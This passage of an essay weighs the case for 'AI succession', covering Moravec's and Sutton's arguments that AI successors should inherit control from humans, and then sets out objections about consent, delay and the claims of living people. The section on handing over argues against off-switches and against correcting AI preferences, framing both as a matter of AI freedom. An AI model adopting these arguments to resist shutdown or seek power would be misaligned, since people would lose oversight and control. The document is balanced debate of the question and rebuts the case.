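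Moravec worried less about idleness. He thought hunter-gatherers had often needed only an afternoon of fishing or picking berries to feed themselves for days, so evolution had prepared people well for life as the idle rich. He also pointed to the oil-rich Gulf states, where foreign workers did most of the labour and most citizens seemed happy. That was his impression, not a survey result, and those citizens still ran their own countries.

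### The case for handing over

Some people think humanity should let its successors take over and need not keep a role for itself. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec looked forward to a world in which the human race had been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He thought people pass on culture as well as genes, and that culture is increasingly stored in books and computers. Once machines could maintain and improve themselves, they could carry on that culture without human bodies. They might do it better, because much of what each person learns is lost when that person dies. Someone who values humanity mainly for its knowledge and ideas could see such machines as true descendants.

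Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, is the best-known living defender of succession. He gave a talk called "AI Succession" in 2023. According to Clark (2023), in *Import AI 340*, Sutton didn't suggest that the machines would kill anyone, and he thought people could arrange a comfortable retirement if they managed the change carefully.

Sutton argued in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession is inevitable. He said that no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He added that the successors could be augmented humans rather than AIs.

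Sutton also thinks people should be proud of this change. Until now, living things have copied themselves without understanding how they work, but people are starting to design minds that they can understand and improve. He ranks this with the appearance of stars, planets and life. The abstract of his talk *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026) says people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

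The moral argument compares AIs to children. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes Sutton asking whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Parents accept that their children will grow up, make their own decisions and perhaps become powerful. If people deserve that freedom because they have a certain kind of mind, it shouldn't matter whether the mind is made of cells or silicon.

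Most people would be horrified if parents genetically engineered a daughter to serve them, then forcibly rewrote her preferences when she started collecting paperclips. But developers hope to do something similar to AIs. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton considers it unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. Sutton wouldn't give every system autonomy, though. He thinks a self-driving car, for instance, should go where its passengers want.

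Losing power also needn't make people worse off. Industrialisation ended the dominance of Europe's landowning aristocrats, but many of them stayed rich or became richer. The strongest case for succession is that AIs could be wiser, happier and far more numerous than people, and that people who insisted on staying in charge would be defending a privilege, as the aristocrats did. Sutton warns against feeling entitled to a good position just because "we are here first".

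### Objections to succession

Sutton's four steps are a prediction, not a reason to welcome the result or hurry it along. The first step is also open to challenge, because governments could limit one dangerous technology without agreeing about how to run the world. Aguirre thinks the small number of chip makers gives them a practical way to do it. Today's AI systems also don't fit Sutton's picture of minds that their designers understand. Developers train them rather than specifying how they work, and know little about what happens inside them.

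The successors might also have no experiences. In his 2014 book, Bostrom compared a technologically advanced society with nobody there to enjoy it to a Disneyland without children. If AIs felt nothing, handing them the future would not be much like leaving it to our children. Even AIs that did have experiences might not want anything worthwhile. Patel points out that people would rightly worry about leaving power to a generation of Nazis, even though Nazis were human, so kinship is not enough. He suggests giving AIs something like a good upbringing, which would make them honest and unwilling to do harm.

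Anyone who judges succession on a cosmic scale has good reason to wait until these questions have answers. By Ord's figures, waiting a century would put only about one in 50 million of the reachable galaxies out of reach. If a century of research had a one-in-a-million chance of turning a worthless future into a good one, its expected gain would be 50 times the loss from the delay. Sutton could answer that nobody has the power to make everyone wait, but that bears on what will happen and gives no reason to prefer a quick handover.

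Living people also have claims, however impressive their successors are. A grown daughter's right to run her own life doesn't entitle her to take over her parents' house and run theirs. So the comparison with children supports giving AIs freedom much more strongly than it supports giving them control over people. The comparison also assumes that the AIs already exist. Developers who haven't yet built a mind that would deserve freedom can avoid wronging it by not building it.

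Nobody has agreed to a handover on humanity's behalf. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Stuart Russell says some people would like to replace human beings with intelligent machines, and adds, "I disagree, we could take a vote on that." Aguirre says that overwhelming majorities, when asked, don't want AI that would replace them. When Patel worried about handing over power, Sutton replied that most people already have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons. That is true, but few people think it is good. Later in the interview, Sutton suggested that any change should be voluntary.

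A handover of the whole planet probably couldn't be voluntary for everyone. If 90 per cent of people voted for it, 800 million would still have refused, and children and future generations would have had no vote. In a 1993 essay, Moravec offered a way to let people choose separately. Anyone who wanted to become a superintelligence would give up their vote, pension and right to live on Earth, and would receive enough money to settle in space. Everyone else would stay and keep control of the planet. But Moravec expected fierce competition in space, where the slow would likely be eaten, and he thought Earth might need a planetary defence.
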